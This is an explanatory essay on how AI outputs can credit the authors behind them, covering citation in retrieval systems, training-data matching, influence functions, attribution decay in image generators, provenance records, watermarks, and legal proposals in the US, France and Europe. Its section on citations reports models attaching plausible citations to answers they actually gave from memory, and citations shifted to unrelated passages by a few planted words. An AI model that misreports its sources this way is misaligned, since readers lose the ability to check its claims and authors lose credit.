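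A system that uses retrieval-augmented generation can number the passages it fetches and instruct the model to put a passage number after each sentence. Software then turns each number into a link. This adds little work, because the system has already fetched the passages, and it requires no access to the training data.

Nothing in this procedure checks whether passage 3 supports the sentence that cites it. A page might say that a songwriter wrote a song in 1978, and the chatbot might cite it for the claim that she wrote the song with her brother. The link works and the page is on topic, but it doesn't support the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in leading commercial models. Their links nearly always worked, but only 39 to 77 per cent of the cited pages supported the claim. When the researchers raised the limit on GPT-5.4's searches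 and other tool calls from 2 to 150, its share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 per cent.

A citation can also support the sentence without being the source the model used. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) explains that a model may answer from memory and then add a citation that only looks plausible. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) tested how easily such citations can be shifted to a different passage. The researchers gave a small open model five passages and asked who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. The researchers then copied four words of that answer into a plot summary of an unrelated Batman episode and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still among the passages.

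The citation moved in this way for 9 to 15 per cent of sentences in three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for about 3 per cent in a set based on other web pages. This shows that a few matching words can outweigh the meaning of a passage. Web pages rarely contain planted words, so these percentages are not error rates for ordinary citations. Three versions of the model with extra training in finding correct answers were no better at citing.

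A right of attribution depends much more on whether readers learn the author's name than on which source the model used. A chatbot that recites a poet's stanza from memory and cites her website gives readers the right name, even though it didn't retrieve the text from there. If it instead copies the stanza from a fan page that omits her name and cites that page, the citation is accurate but doesn't credit her.

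Retrieval also makes some distortions easy to catch, because software can compare a quotation with the fetched page character by character and reject the answer if a line differs. According to Onweller and colleagues, Anthropic offers developers a citation tool that identifies the exact characters in a source document.

### Matching an answer against the training text

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, publishes the training data of its OLMo language models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of this data for passages that also appear in a model's answer.

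The tool relies on an index that lists every position in the training text in alphabetical order of the words that follow. All copies of a phrase are therefore next to each other, and the software can find them by repeatedly halving the list, much as a person looks up a name in a phone book. This takes about 40 steps, and doubling the amount of text would add only one. The tool then handles each answer as follows:

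1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training text.
2. It keeps the rarest stretches, about one for every twenty tokens of the answer.
3. It fetches up to ten documents containing each stretch.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and snippets from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how well their words fit the question and answer.

For answers averaging 458 tokens, the first three steps took about 4.5 seconds on a machine with 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of disk space.

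Some of these settings would work badly for lyrics. A matched stretch can't continue past a line break, so the tool treats a correctly reproduced four-line chorus as four separate matches. If the chorus is 30 tokens long and makes up the whole answer, the tool keeps only two of them. When a line occurs in more than ten documents, the tool picks ten at random. A famous lyric may be on hundreds of pages, and all ten chosen pages might omit the songwriter's name. Liu and Blanton's team built the tool for exploring training data and warns against treating its results as citations. A provider that wanted to credit songwriters could change these settings.

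Exact matching has a more basic problem with altered text. If a model changes one word in the middle of a twelve-word line, only two short fragments still match, and each may occur in thousands of unrelated documents. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found the same effect in code. After the researchers renamed variables, OLMoTrace did well on passages of seven tokens but much worse than a rival method on passages longer than fifteen.

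A newer system, *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026), can find near matches, in which some words differ, are missing or have been added. It represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words that have similar uses. A search for "olympics gold medalist" also finds "olympics silver medalist". In tests with queries of up to ten tokens, it searched 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds for 95 per cent of queries. The index took 53.8 hours to build and fills 21.6 terabytes.

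Looser matching would help with a garbled chorus, but it still compares individual words, so it would not match "U.S." with "United States". It also produces more false matches. For example, it could match a phrase about a gold medallist with one about a silver medallist, who is a different person. Someone would have to decide whether the shared words are distinctive enough to belong to an author.

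A provider could avoid many of these problems by matching answers against a catalogue of works instead of the training data. A music publisher's catalogue contains the correct lyrics and the songwriter's name, so the software could supply the credit and show which lines the model had changed. A match does not prove that the model trained on the song, but a whole chorus is unlikely to match by coincidence.

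### Estimating which texts influenced an answer

Influence functions estimate what would happen to an output if the developer removed one text from the training data and trained the model again. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula:

I(z, z′) = ∇L(θ, z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(θ, z)

- z is the training text, and z′ is the output.
- θ stands for the model's weights at the end of training.
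- L is the loss, a number that is higher when the model predicts a text badly.
- ∇L is the gradient, a list showing how steeply the loss rises or falls as each weight changes.
- ᵀ means that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry and the results added up, after the adjustment by H⁻¹.
- H is the Hessian, a table describing how sharply the average training loss curves around the final weights. H⁻¹ is its inverse, which reduces the score where sharp curvature would keep the weights from moving far.

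A positive score means that removing the training text would make the output less likely.

Suppose a tiny model only has to choose between "soft" and "cold" after the words "The snow is". Its single weight, p, is the probability of "soft". The training data consists of three poems. Anna and Ben both wrote "The snow is soft", and Clara wrote "The snow is cold". Training sets p to 2/3, and the model then writes "soft".

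The loss is −ln p for "soft" and −ln(1 − p) for "cold". At p = 2/3, the gradient is −1.5 for "soft" and 3 for "cold", and the average curvature H is 4.5. Anna's score is therefore (−1.5 × −1.5) / 4.5 = 0.5, and Clara's is (−1.5 × 3) / 4.5 = −1. Dividing a text's score by three, the number of training texts, gives the estimated change in the loss for "soft" if that text is removed.

| Removed text | Influence score | Estimated change in loss | Actual change after retraining |
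|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, "The snow is soft" | 0.5 | +0.17 | +0.29 |
| Ben, "The snow is soft" | 0.5 | +0.17 | +0.29 |
| Clara, "The snow is cold" | −1 | −0.33 | −0.41 |

The estimates have the right sign but are too small, because the formula assumes a slight change to the training data and removing one poem in three is a large change. Anna and Ben also get the same score, even if Ben copied the line from Anna and only she is its author.

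A real model has billions of weights, so its Hessian would have billions of rows and columns, and researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training continues until the loss reaches its minimum, but developers usually stop earlier. Even small tests take a lot of computing time. Sindlinger and colleagues estimate that repeating their experiments, including training the models, would take about 730 hours on a graphics processor. Their largest training set had 5.6 billion tokens, roughly one eight-hundredth of OLMo's.

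To check whether tracing methods give high scores to the right texts, Sindlinger and colleagues trained models with and without the sentences that should teach a particular fact or grammatical pattern. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86 per cent of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained the pattern. Facts were much harder to trace. With one method, only 19 per cent of the top sentences mentioned both names in the fact, such as Paris and France for the fact that Paris is the capital of France, while 66 per cent mentioned just one. Some of those sentences may have influenced the model, but it would be strange to pay or credit their authors for the fact. The researchers warn that mistaken scores could lead to unfair compensation.

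These models were small, and *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that the gap between influential texts and texts that state the fact narrows in larger models. It also cites research in which no single method was best at every task. For image generators, *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) found that the top results of two methods almost never overlapped by more than 35 per cent. Two methods could therefore credit largely different artists for the same picture.

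### Attribution decay in image generators

In the snow example, removing Anna's poem lowers the probability of "soft" from 67 to 50 per cent. If 2,000 poems had "soft" and 1,000 had "cold", removing one "soft" poem would lower it only from 66.67 to 66.66 per cent. *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (Dai and Gifford, 2026) reports a similar effect in image generators and calls it attribution decay.

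Testing each image's influence exactly would normally mean training a new model without that image. The two MIT researchers instead built generators out of several smaller models, each trained on a different part of the data, and averaged their predictions. To remove an image's influence, they switched off every smaller model trained on it.

This method works because each image is used to train a different combination of components. With four components and two per image, there are six possible combinations. Switching off the two components trained on one image always leaves at least one trained on any other image. Twenty components, with ten per image, would be enough for 184,756 images. The method is exact but must be built into the generator from the start. An earlier study of such ensembles, *Training Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2023), estimated that they could need 10 to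 50 times the usual resources for training and use.

Dai and Gifford trained 24 of these generators on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections. They generated an image, then regenerated it from the same random noise after removing each unit of training data in turn. A unit was usually one image, but in six generators it was every picture of one person, and in two it was every work by one artist. An image's "counterfactual radius" is the largest change that any removal caused. A small radius means that no single unit made much difference to the image.

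The radius shrank as the training sets grew. In a curve fitted on logarithmic scales, training set size explained about 85 per cent of the variation in average radius when the researchers compared pixels, and 59 per cent when they compared what the images showed. To check that their unusual design had not caused the result, they also trained 1,282 ordinary models from scratch on small sets of handwritten digits, and the radius still shrank. It also shrank when they removed the same proportion of the data each time.

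A generator trained on 1,336 artworks produced an image whose closest match was *Man in Prayer*, a fifteenth-century painting by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Removing Campin's works from the training data changed the image considerably. A generator trained on 50,000 artworks produced a landscape closest to one by Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's works left it almost unchanged. Crediting Jones because his picture was the most similar would therefore have been misleading.

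Dai and Gifford conclude that tracing a commercial generator's output to a single image or artist is practically impossible, because such generators may train on around a billion images. That is a reasonable extrapolation for typical outputs, though the finding about artists comes from only two generators. Strictly unattributable images were rare in the one test that looked for them: only 14 of 3,731 black-and-white digits stayed exactly the same whichever unit the researchers removed. Calling other images unattributable depends on treating small changes as no change.

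The result concerns removing one unit at a time. Removing one "soft" poem in 2,000 changes almost nothing, but removing all the "soft" poems would stop the model from writing "soft". Dai and Gifford accept that their findings do not rule out tracing an output to a large group of works, and that even very large generators sometimes nearly copy a training image, at a rate of about one in a million in earlier research. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) calls it an open question whether attribution decay also affects language models, although Dai and Gifford think it likely because large text collections also contain repetition.

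They suggest, less convincingly, that an unattributable output refutes "access", the requirement in a US infringement claim that the defendant had an opportunity to copy the work. A developer that trained on a painting had that opportunity.

Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, gives the example of a developer who removes all of David Hockney's paintings from the training data. Parodies and photographs of *A Bigger Splash* might remain, and the generator could still produce something like it. Yavuz notes that a defendant could then argue that there was no infringement. But if the new picture reproduces Hockney's composition recognisably, the generator has copied it through other people's copies, and British copyright law expressly covers indirect copying. The lyrics in the Munich case raise the same issue, because Zuckowski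 would still be the author of the chorus of "Es schneit" even though removing one of the several hundred web pages that contain it would probably make no difference to the output.

### Marking a file's origin

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains a standard for recording where a file came from. As C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) explains, an image generator can attach a record with the time of creation, the name of the tool, a code meaning that a trained model made the image and, optionally, the name of the model. The software also stores a hash, a short value calculated from the file's contents, and signs the record with a private key, so a viewer's software can check whether the record or the file has changed.

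Attaching a signed provenance record to an output takes little computation and requires no training data. The signature shows who made the record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that its contents are true. A screenshot of the output also doesn't include the record.

The record can point to a human author if the user starts with a particular work. If a user uploads an illustrator's signed drawing for editing, the new record can list it as an "ingredient" and keep the link to her own record. The standard is much less useful for works the model learned from in training, because any reference a generator could attach to its training data would be the same for every picture it makes.

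A watermark is part of the content, so it can survive the loss of a separate record. In images, it slightly changes the pixels. In text, one common method uses a secret key to divide the possible tokens into two halves at each step, and makes the model favour one half. In 200 tokens written by a person, about 100 would come from the favoured half, usually give or take 7. If a detector counts 140, a machine almost certainly wrote the text. In a 20-token poem, the same bias would give 14 instead of 10, which happens by chance fairly often.

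Watermarks work especially badly on memorised lyrics. When one word has a 99 per cent chance of coming next, a watermark's slight bias towards other words has almost no effect, so a copied chorus carries hardly any watermark. A bias strong enough to mark the chorus would have to change some of its words, which would itself distort the lyrics.

The watermark also depends on the provider's key, not on the works in the training data, so the same key marks a love poem and a recipe. *Watermark Degradation Across Model Iterations* (2026) examines how image watermarks weaken when developers train new models on marked pictures.

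### What the law asks for and who has the data

An author has a right of attribution in a recognisable work, so a court has to compare the output with that work. Text matching comes closest to this comparison. It can show that four lines are Zuckowski's and that the next eight are not in any of his songs, which would help with claims about both missing credit and distortion. It fails when the output keeps protected expression but changes the words, as in a translation or a new scene with a novelist's characters.

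A songwriter who has listened to a thousand songs is influenced by all of them, but the law doesn't treat their writers as co-authors of her next song. An influence score spread over a million training texts gives the writers of those texts no better claim to be named. Such scores might help to divide licence income if they become reliable enough. Wührl and colleagues note that some payments could instead come from blanket licences, which don't require tracing each output.

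| Method | What it needs | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Citing retrieved documents | The fetched pages | The provider, and users if the pages are public |
| Matching training text | The complete training data and a large index | The provider, or anyone for open models such as OLMo |
| Matching a catalogue | Correct texts with authors' names | Publishers and some collecting societies |
| Influence functions | The training data, the model's weights and a lot of computing power | The provider, or well-equipped researchers for open models |
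| Removal by switching off components | A model designed for it and a record of which component saw what | The developer |
| C2PA records | A signing key to create them, but only ordinary software to check them | The provider creates them, and anyone can check them |
| Watermarks | Usually the provider's key or detector | The provider and anyone it gives access to |

Authors are therefore least able to use the methods that would tell them most about a commercial model's training. A poet can search OLMo's training data but not ChatGPT's. Providers can search their own training data, and Liu and Blanton's team says that OLMoTrace can work with any model if the company running the model has the full training data. Providers have a reason not to offer the same tool to the public, because showing matched documents could expose copyrighted or private text. But a provider could run the search internally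 and show users only the author's name, or block an answer whose lines differ from the original.

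## Proposals for a legal duty to credit authors

French and German authors can demand credit when a chatbot reproduces a recognisable part of their work, while American authors mostly cannot. Several proposals would create a broader duty to credit the people behind an AI output, in some cases even people whose work is unrecognisable in it. The proposals differ in what triggers the duty, who must credit whom, what form the credit takes and who enforces it.

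To compare these proposals, suppose a user asks a chatbot for a short poem about a lighthouse. Four lines of the answer closely follow a poem by one living poet, and the poems of 40,000 other people each influenced the wording very slightly. Suppose also that the provider knows all this, although current tracing methods could not reliably establish it.

### A US duty to disclose training works

In *The New Art Forgers*, Geddes proposes that Congress require AI companies to disclose in each output's metadata the copyrighted works they trained on. This information is stored with the file, but viewers don't normally see it. The main example is the late illustrator Kim Jung Gi, whose works someone known as 5you used to train an image model. Geddes argues that an artist in Kim's position has an interest both in people knowing that the model learned from his work and in their not thinking that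 he drew its pictures. The metadata would therefore name Kim as the source of the training images and add that he "did not endorse this work".

The duty would apply only to AI companies. Geddes imagines an assistant who has worked with Kim for years and paints new pictures in his style by hand. Few people would want the law to make her credit him for every picture, and a general duty of that kind would have no obvious limit, since anyone who painted a sleeping woman might have to acknowledge Titian and Giorgione.

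Deciding whom to credit is easy in Kim's case because 5you trained the model only on Kim's work. For models trained on billions of works, Geddes considers requiring disclosure only when one copyright owner's works make up more than half of the training data. The Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, similarly guarantees the first writer of an original screenplay a credit if they contributed more than 33 per cent of the final script.

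Geddes also explains that this threshold doesn't measure how much a particular answer depends on an author's work. Anthropic's chatbot Claude once set out the theory of contextual integrity without naming Helen Nissenbaum, who developed it. Her writings are a tiny fraction of Claude's training data, but the answer depended on them entirely. The lighthouse poet would also miss the threshold. If she has published 300 poems of 150 tokens each, they make up about one hundred-millionth of a training set the size of OLMo's, which is too small a share by a factor of about 50 million.

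Geddes concludes that attributing individual outputs is better, but acknowledges that it is technically difficult. Enforcement also needs more work. The proposal is modelled on the EU AI Act, which suggests supervision by a regulator, but Geddes leaves open how the duty would deal with trade secrets. Bambauer and Woods, who expect Congress to reject attribution rights for AI-generated works, would presumably consider the proposal unlikely to succeed.

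Metadata also works better for images than for text. People can easily remove it from an image file, as Geddes notes, but text copied from a chat window usually has none.

### The French bill of 2023 and what followed

On 12 September 2023, eight members of the French National Assembly introduced bill no. 1630, *Proposition de loi visant à encadrer l'intelligence artificielle par le droit d'auteur* (Vuilletet, Pitollat and colleagues, 2023). It proposed that every AI-generated work carry the words "œuvre générée par IA" ("AI-generated work") and the names of the authors whose works had made it possible. This duty applied whether or not the output resembled those works. The bill did not specify who had to add the names, or what would happen if they didn't.

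Another article would give the rights in a work created by an AI system without direct human intervention to the authors whose works it drew on, or to their successors. If nobody could determine where those works came from, a further article would require the company operating the system to pay a tax to a collecting society. The government would set the rate by decree.

The copyright scholar Andrés Guadamuz criticised the bill in TechnoLlama's *French lawmakers propose new copyright law about generative AI*. He knew of no method for listing the works behind a chatbot's answer, so he expected companies would normally pay the tax, and he called the bill a land-grab by collecting societies. Foreign authors who didn't join a French society would get nothing. His criticism is convincing, and the tax might also have discouraged companies from tracing their sources, because a company that could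 not identify them would have owed the tax without having to credit anyone.

Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Bill aiming to regulate artificial intelligence through copyright (Bill 1630)* lists no step after the bill's introduction. The Assembly's term ended in June 2024, and bills it has not adopted by the end of its term lapse.

French legislators have since concentrated on helping authors prove that an AI provider used their work. In December 2025 a group of senators introduced a bill under which courts would presume such use if the evidence made it likely, unless the provider proved otherwise. The Senate passed a version of it. In the National Assembly, Ludmann (2026) proposed in *Amendement N°AC5* that authors could ask a provider how it had used their works in training if its model imitated their style closely enough to risk confusing the public. If the provider refused or did not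 reply within 60 days, the law would presume that it had used them.

Ludmann stressed that the amendment would not protect style itself. It would give authors information, not a credit. *Proposition de loi relative à l’instauration d’une présomption d’utilisation des contenus culturels* (Assemblée nationale, 2026) leaves the Senate's version unchanged, so the committee did not adopt the amendment. In July a deputy was still asking the government to put the bill on the agenda (Maurel, *Inscription à l'ordre du jour de la PPL dite Darcos*).

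### European and international proposals

Demetriades argues in a thesis that the EU should harmonise the right of attribution, because this would protect authors and because differing national rules hinder the internal market. Demetriades prefers the French version of the right to the Swedish one in most respects. The main purpose is to help audiences recognise human work. The EU could prohibit AI labels that people might confuse with an author's own mark, and introduce a symbol for copyright works to match the one proposed for AI-generated media.

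Under a harmonised right, as under existing national rights, anyone using a recognisable part of a work would presumably have to name its author, who could sue if not credited. The change would matter most to authors with weak protection under national law, and to providers that now face 27 sets of rules. The idea has a little political support. The preamble of the European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) refers to authors' "moral and material interests", a phrase from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but a preamble to a non-binding resolution gives nobody a right to credit.

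*AI, Authorship, Copyright, and Human Originality* proposes a global framework of eleven draft articles. They respond to gaps in existing law that the researchers identified using MATH-COPE, a separate matrix of legal and practical themes. Article 5 would extend the rights of attribution and integrity to AI-generated copies of an author's style, voice and likeness. Article 6 would require people to disclose the use of AI in creative works, including the models and datasets involved. Article 7 would prohibit using a dead person's style, voice or likeness without permission from the heirs or estate.

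The enforcement provisions are more detailed than those in the French bill. Authors could send a notice and demand a correction within a fixed time, and courts could order injunctions, damages or a corrective statement. But the articles do not define how close a copy of a style has to be. The paper lists the lack of reliable measures of stylistic similarity among the shortcomings of existing proposals. The summary of Article 7 also gives no end date. Without one, a novelist's heirs could control a way of writing long after the copyright in all the novels had expired.

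The Council of Europe, a 46-state organisation separate from the EU, has taken a more cautious approach to credit. In *Copyright enforcement in the artificial intelligence environment*, Jensen (2026) drafted a resolution for its Parliamentary Assembly that calls on member states to make providers disclose their training data. If a commercial provider failed to do so, the law would presume that it had trained on protected works. AI-generated content would need a label that both people and software can read. The draft includes no provision for naming authors in an output.

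### Voluntary credit

Some providers already credit sources without a legal duty. In *Attribution in the Age of AI* (2026), published by the licensing organisation Creative Commons, Jack Hardinges and Irina Bejan argue that missing credit is not an inevitable result of how AI works, mainly because retrieval systems can cite the pages they fetch. Creative Commons recommends giving the title, author, source and licence, but Hardinges and Bejan acknowledge that most systems give less. They also cite a study in which more than 30 per cent of answers from leading search-enabled models had no attribution.

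Creative Commons has also been developing CC signals, which let the holder of a collection of works state conditions for its use by AI developers. Every signal in the version it presented in 2025 included a request for credit. Compliance depends mainly on social norms, so a developer that ignores a signal may face no penalty.

Music has its own system of credits, which affects payments. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Koempel on AI, Authorship and Attribution* (2026), crediting music made with AI still starts with a declaration by the writer or artist. This works only if they know how the music was made and describe it truthfully. Publishers, collecting societies, AI providers and platforms may each have some of the missing information, so Koempel calls for them to cooperate at a cost each can reasonably bear.

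Koempel is mainly interested in how much of a song a human created. A musician who set the lighthouse poem to music could honestly declare that AI had written the words without knowing that they follow someone else's poem.

### What the lighthouse poem would carry

| Proposal | Credit printed or attached | What the poet gains |
|---|---|---|
| US metadata duty, all training works | A hidden list of the copyrighted training works | One entry among millions |
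| US metadata duty, 50 per cent threshold | None | Nothing |
| French bill 1630 | An AI label and 40,001 names, or only the label if nobody can trace the works | A place in the list, or possibly a share of the tax |
| Harmonised EU right | Her name, if the lines reuse her protected expression | Credit, and a similar claim in every member state |
| Global framework of eleven articles | An AI label and her name, even if the model copied only her style | Credit, and possibly a share of revenue |
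| French amendment on style | None | Information about training, or a presumption of use |
| Council of Europe draft | An AI label | Evidence for a copyright claim |
| Creative Commons format | Title, author, source and licence, if the system fetched her poem | A link that readers can follow |

At two words per name, the full French list would be about 80,000 words long, and it would not show which poet's lines the model followed. Naming only that poet would let readers find the original and see what the model had changed.

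The wording of the credit also matters, because if the chatbot prints "by" and the poet's name, it attributes altered lines to her. It can avoid this by printing "closely follows" and the title of her poem instead. None of the proposals deals with wording as carefully as Geddes's disclaimer, which distinguishes being a source from being the author.

If the model imitated the poet's style without copying any of her lines, a harmonised right of attribution would probably not help her. The global framework would still require that she be credited. The French amendment would help her if readers might think she wrote the poem, which is unlikely because it is only four lines long and she has few readers.

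### What creators want

According to Kyi and colleagues, Monica Boța-Moisin coined the slogan "consent, credit and compensation" in 2017 in connection with the cultural property of Indigenous peoples, and creative workers later adopted it in their campaign over generative AI. Kyi and colleagues cite research showing that credit is very valuable to creative workers and helps their careers. In their own interviews, they found that the three principles are harder to apply than the slogan makes them sound, and that workers want protections that neither governments nor companies currently provide.

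The interviews summarised in *AI, Authorship, Copyright, and Human Originality* included writers, musicians, visual artists and voice actors. They worried about losing their work and their moral identity, and they opposed recognising AI as a co-creator. They wanted protection for their style and voice, including after death. They also considered payment for both training and outputs critical, so credit alone would not have satisfied them.

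Many authors would rather keep their work out of AI. Jensen cites a joint statement in which European organisations representing writers, journalists and translators said that most of the people they represent strictly opposed the use of their work to develop generative AI and did not want to support a system designed to replace them. These organisations are campaigning on the issue, so their statement is weaker evidence than a survey of their members would be. Still, being credited would do little for authors who never wanted their work used as training data.

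The public is more favourable to credit. According to the Pew Research Center's summary of a 2024 survey, cited by Geddes, many Americans think generative AI programs should credit their sources. Readers also have a practical reason to want credit, since they can use a source to check an answer.

### Long lists and uncertain percentages

Open-source software shows what can happen when a duty to credit covers too many people. According to Geddes, the lists of names that its licences require can run to tens of thousands of pages. Some companies pass on a project's entire source code because that is less work than compiling the credits. Programmers once used such credits to impress employers, but hardly anyone will notice a name in a list that long.

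A duty to credit could be limited to authors whose expression is recognisable in the output. For example, if a model generated a poem about a lighthouse in which only one poet's expression was recognisable, that poet would be credited, and the other 40,000 poets in the training data would not.

A rule based on percentages would be much harder to defend. For example, the law might require credit for anyone responsible for at least 33 per cent of an output. If one tracing method put the lighthouse poet's share at 36 per cent and another put it at 30, her right to be named would depend on which software the provider had chosen. According to Legal Theory Blog's abstract of Koempel's paper, it is doubtful that technology can yet put a reliable percentage even on the human and AI contributions to a song.

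Counting words avoids the uncertainty but doesn't measure how much an author's work contributed to a particular output. On TechnoLlama, Guadamuz estimated that his writing came to about 2.2 million tokens, or 0.0004 per cent of GPT-3's training data, assuming OpenAI had used everything he wrote. That percentage would be the same whether the model repeated one of his blog posts or wrote a recipe.

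Whether someone must be named is a yes-or-no question, which a court can decide by comparing two texts. Percentages are needed mainly to divide money. Universal Music has partnered with the start-up ProRata.ai on a system that would pay artists in proportion to the use of their work. The parties to a licence can agree on a rough formula for dividing payments, as long as nobody presents it to readers as a measure of who wrote what.

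### Credit instead of payment

Printing a name costs a provider much less than paying for a licence, so authors have reason to worry that legislators will offer them only credit. Geddes, for example, presents attribution as an alternative to stronger economic rights. In the lawsuit against Meta, Judge Chhabria suggested that AI training might harm authors by flooding the market with competing books, even if those books copied none of their sentences. Geddes fears that this reasoning would eventually threaten human writers too, because any new book similar enough to an older one might count as an infringement. Credit would send readers to the original author without restricting anyone's writing.

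No one knows how many readers would follow such a credit, and Geddes accepts that credit cannot repair every loss. When ChatGPT users posted huge numbers of pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli in March 2025, most people already knew where the style came from, so labelling each picture would not have made the style distinctive again.

The research on creative workers who accept less money in exchange for attribution doesn't settle the matter, because it concerned credit for their own work. They may value credit for a machine's version of it much less. But a duty to credit can coexist with a separate duty to pay, and the global framework includes both. If a legislature can pass only one, a credit rule would help the lighthouse poet's reputation, while a payment rule would help her income.

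### Names on unwanted work

Some authors would be horrified to be credited on AI outputs. In 2023 the artist Tomer Hanuka found 400 generated images in his style on sale under his name. Hayao Miyazaki, co-founder of Studio Ghibli, is known for his contempt for AI art, but a law that automatically required credit would attach his name to the scenes of war and the September 11 attacks that users have generated in his style.

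A disclaimer helps, but Geddes doubts that it always removes the first impression. The Museum of Modern Art in New York sells "Joan Miró" earrings for 96 dollars. A customer learns only on closer inspection that a Spanish jewellery brand made them in cooperation with the artist's estate.

The better solution is to let authors decide whether to be credited, as section 13 of the German Copyright Act does. They could choose a credit, a disclaimer or no mention. Providers would need to know an author's choice before printing anything, and the registers of training permissions that would support the global framework could record it. Registration should remain voluntary because, as Demetriades points out, a copyright register could conflict with an author's right to remain anonymous.

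### Small developers

Geddes acknowledges that compiling even the title, author and date of every work in a training set of billions is extremely expensive. A university group that publishes a free model could not afford it, though OpenAI probably could. Guadamuz warned that the French tax would also have applied to open-source operators, and that companies might have stopped serving France.

*AI, Authorship, Copyright, and Human Originality* proposes lighter audits for small companies and non-profit organisations, and reduced liability for those that follow standard licensing and disclosure procedures. That is sensible, but a developer's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to credit artists. Someone like 5you, who trains a model on a single artist's work, needs to name only that artist. An exemption for every small developer would release 5you from the duty where it is easiest to meet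 and most useful to the artist. A better exemption would excuse small developers from tracing unknown sources but still require them to credit artists whose works they deliberately selected.
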